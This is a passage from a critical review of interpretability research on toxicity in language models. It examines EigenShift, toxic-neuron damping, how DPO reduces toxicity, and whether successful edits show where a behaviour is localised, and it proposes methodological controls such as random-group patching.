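Shaik and colleagues report that EigenShift has the best combined score for toxicity and perplexity on every model except MPT-7B. That exception seems to be an error, because they list a 99.75% reduction for the damping rule on MPT-7B, but the reduction calculated from their own rates is 75%. With the corrected figure, EigenShift would have the better score on that model too.

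EigenShift is a reasonable way to suppress toxic words, but it doesn't show that the model has separate units for detecting and generating toxicity. It edits the final matrix, which comes after every layer, so all earlier activations on a given text stay the same. The model therefore keeps whatever it uses to detect toxicity, whichever directions the analyst chooses. Because the matrix comes last, the edit can also work wherever in the model the toxicity originated.

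The choice of directions does not hold topic fixed either. In one example from Shaik and colleagues, the unedited model continues a prompt about an "alleged ringleader" with a sentence about men accused of raping a girl. After the edit, the sentence refers to an assault instead. They present this as steering away from a toxic term, but the original sentence reports a crime and is not itself abusive. The edit made the subject vaguer without making the tone more civil.

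Waldis and colleagues found that the correlation between how strongly models encode toxicity and how much toxic text they write can be positive or negative, depending on the comparison. Across six kinds of toxicity, including threats and profanity, models wrote more of the kinds that their activations encoded more strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81. However, models that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly than other models did wrote less toxic text, with a correlation as strong as −0.89 on toxic prompts. Instruction tuning may partly explain this negative correlation, since it both lowers toxicity and strengthens the encoding of the prompt's toxicity.

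Waldis and colleagues' layer-skipping experiment on OLMo is better evidence that detecting toxicity can restrain a model. Skipping layers raised toxicity by as much as 16 points for profanity, but only slightly for threats. However, they skipped only layers where toxicity was easy to read. Skipping layers that encode it weakly would show whether the increase comes from losing that information or from damaging the model in general.

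In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) looked for toxicity with lenses, which translate a component's activation into predictions of the next word. In a model with 8 billion parameters, five attention heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic signal that the lenses detected. The researchers then subtracted a toxicity direction at six kinds of location in the model. Subtracting it from the outputs of MLP blocks reduced toxic text the most, even though the lenses detected the least toxicity there. The text became more toxic when they subtracted it from the inputs to MLP blocks, where the lenses had detected a lot of toxicity.

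Pettyjohn and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.43 between detected toxicity and intervention success. With only six kinds of location, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The result shows that detected toxicity is a poor guide to where to intervene, but not that locations with more detected toxicity are generally worse places to intervene.

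### The toxic-neuron studies and topic

In 2024, Suau and colleagues chose neurons that separated toxic from non-toxic Wikipedia comments, without pairing the comments by subject. Damping these neurons was less effective in a later comparison by Shaik and colleagues. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, toxicity fell by a factor of 1.5, compared with 2.2 in the original study, and perplexity rose by 2.0 instead of 0.7. Different settings could explain these differences.

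The same comparison included a cruder method that sets the selected neurons to zero. In LLaMA-2, this eliminated toxic completions but raised perplexity from 6 to about 43,500. The model had stopped producing readable text, so we can't infer the neurons' role from the lack of toxic completions.

In the other 2024 study, Lee and colleagues proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues adapted Lee's method for finding these neurons. They compared the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream with the direction of a toxicity probe, and checked whether any of the ten tokens closest to the vector was toxic. This method selects neurons by their output, so it is less likely than an activation score to pick a pure detector. But neither step holds topic fixed, and a vector close to nine words about immigration and one slur would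 pass the token check.

These neurons explained at most a quarter of DPO's effect, which refutes the claim that DPO works mainly through them. But they make up less than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, so even the lowest estimate, 2.5% of the effect, is at least 50 times their share of the neurons. Patching random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layers would show how unusual that is.

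DPO partly controls for topic because it trains on a preferred and a rejected continuation of the same prompt, so the prompt's subject cannot explain the preference. The continuations can still differ in subject, though, and a model could learn to avoid provocative subjects rather than discuss them civilly. Yang and colleagues report one reduction in toxicity per model, which doesn't distinguish the two.

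Preference training also changes much besides toxicity. Waldis and colleagues probed models after DPO and found that the activations held less information about toxicity, especially in the upper layers, but also less about unrelated properties such as input length. A component that changes during DPO may therefore have nothing to do with toxic output.

### Why suppression can succeed or fail for other reasons

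Editing one location in a model can control a behaviour that the location does not normally produce. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at each chosen location. In their example, the best edits at random locations changed the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

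This conclusion applies most strongly to edits optimised by an algorithm to produce the desired output. Replacing an activation with one from a civil prompt on the same topic gives the analyst much less freedom, so success is more informative. If a method tunes the strength or direction of its edits, the analyst should tune them equally hard for the random components. Otherwise the identified components may outperform the random ones only because their edits were tuned more.

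*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly each layer seemed to store a fact with how well edits to that layer changed the fact. After accounting for which layer was edited, the localisation results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Editing a layer could similarly reduce toxicity even if that layer contributes little to it.

A failure to reduce toxicity is just as hard to interpret. Suppressing one component may have no effect if another can substitute for it, so the analyst should also suppress components in pairs and larger groups. The component may also be active only on topics missing from the held-out prompts, or the intervention may be too weak. Some interventions also have side effects that hide a real contribution, which may have happened when Beniwal and Singh edited attention blocks and measured toxicity rose.

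Localising toxicity to a few components also implies that the other components matter much less. When Wang and colleagues masked 36 heads, more than 80% of the toxicity remained, so those heads may contribute to toxic output without being its main source. To test whether a small group of components is enough by itself, an analyst can patch only that group's activations from a hostile prompt into a run on a civil prompt about the same topic. If toxicity rises nearly to the level of the hostile prompt, and patching random groups of the same size has little effect, that is much stronger evidence for localisation than suppression alone can provide.
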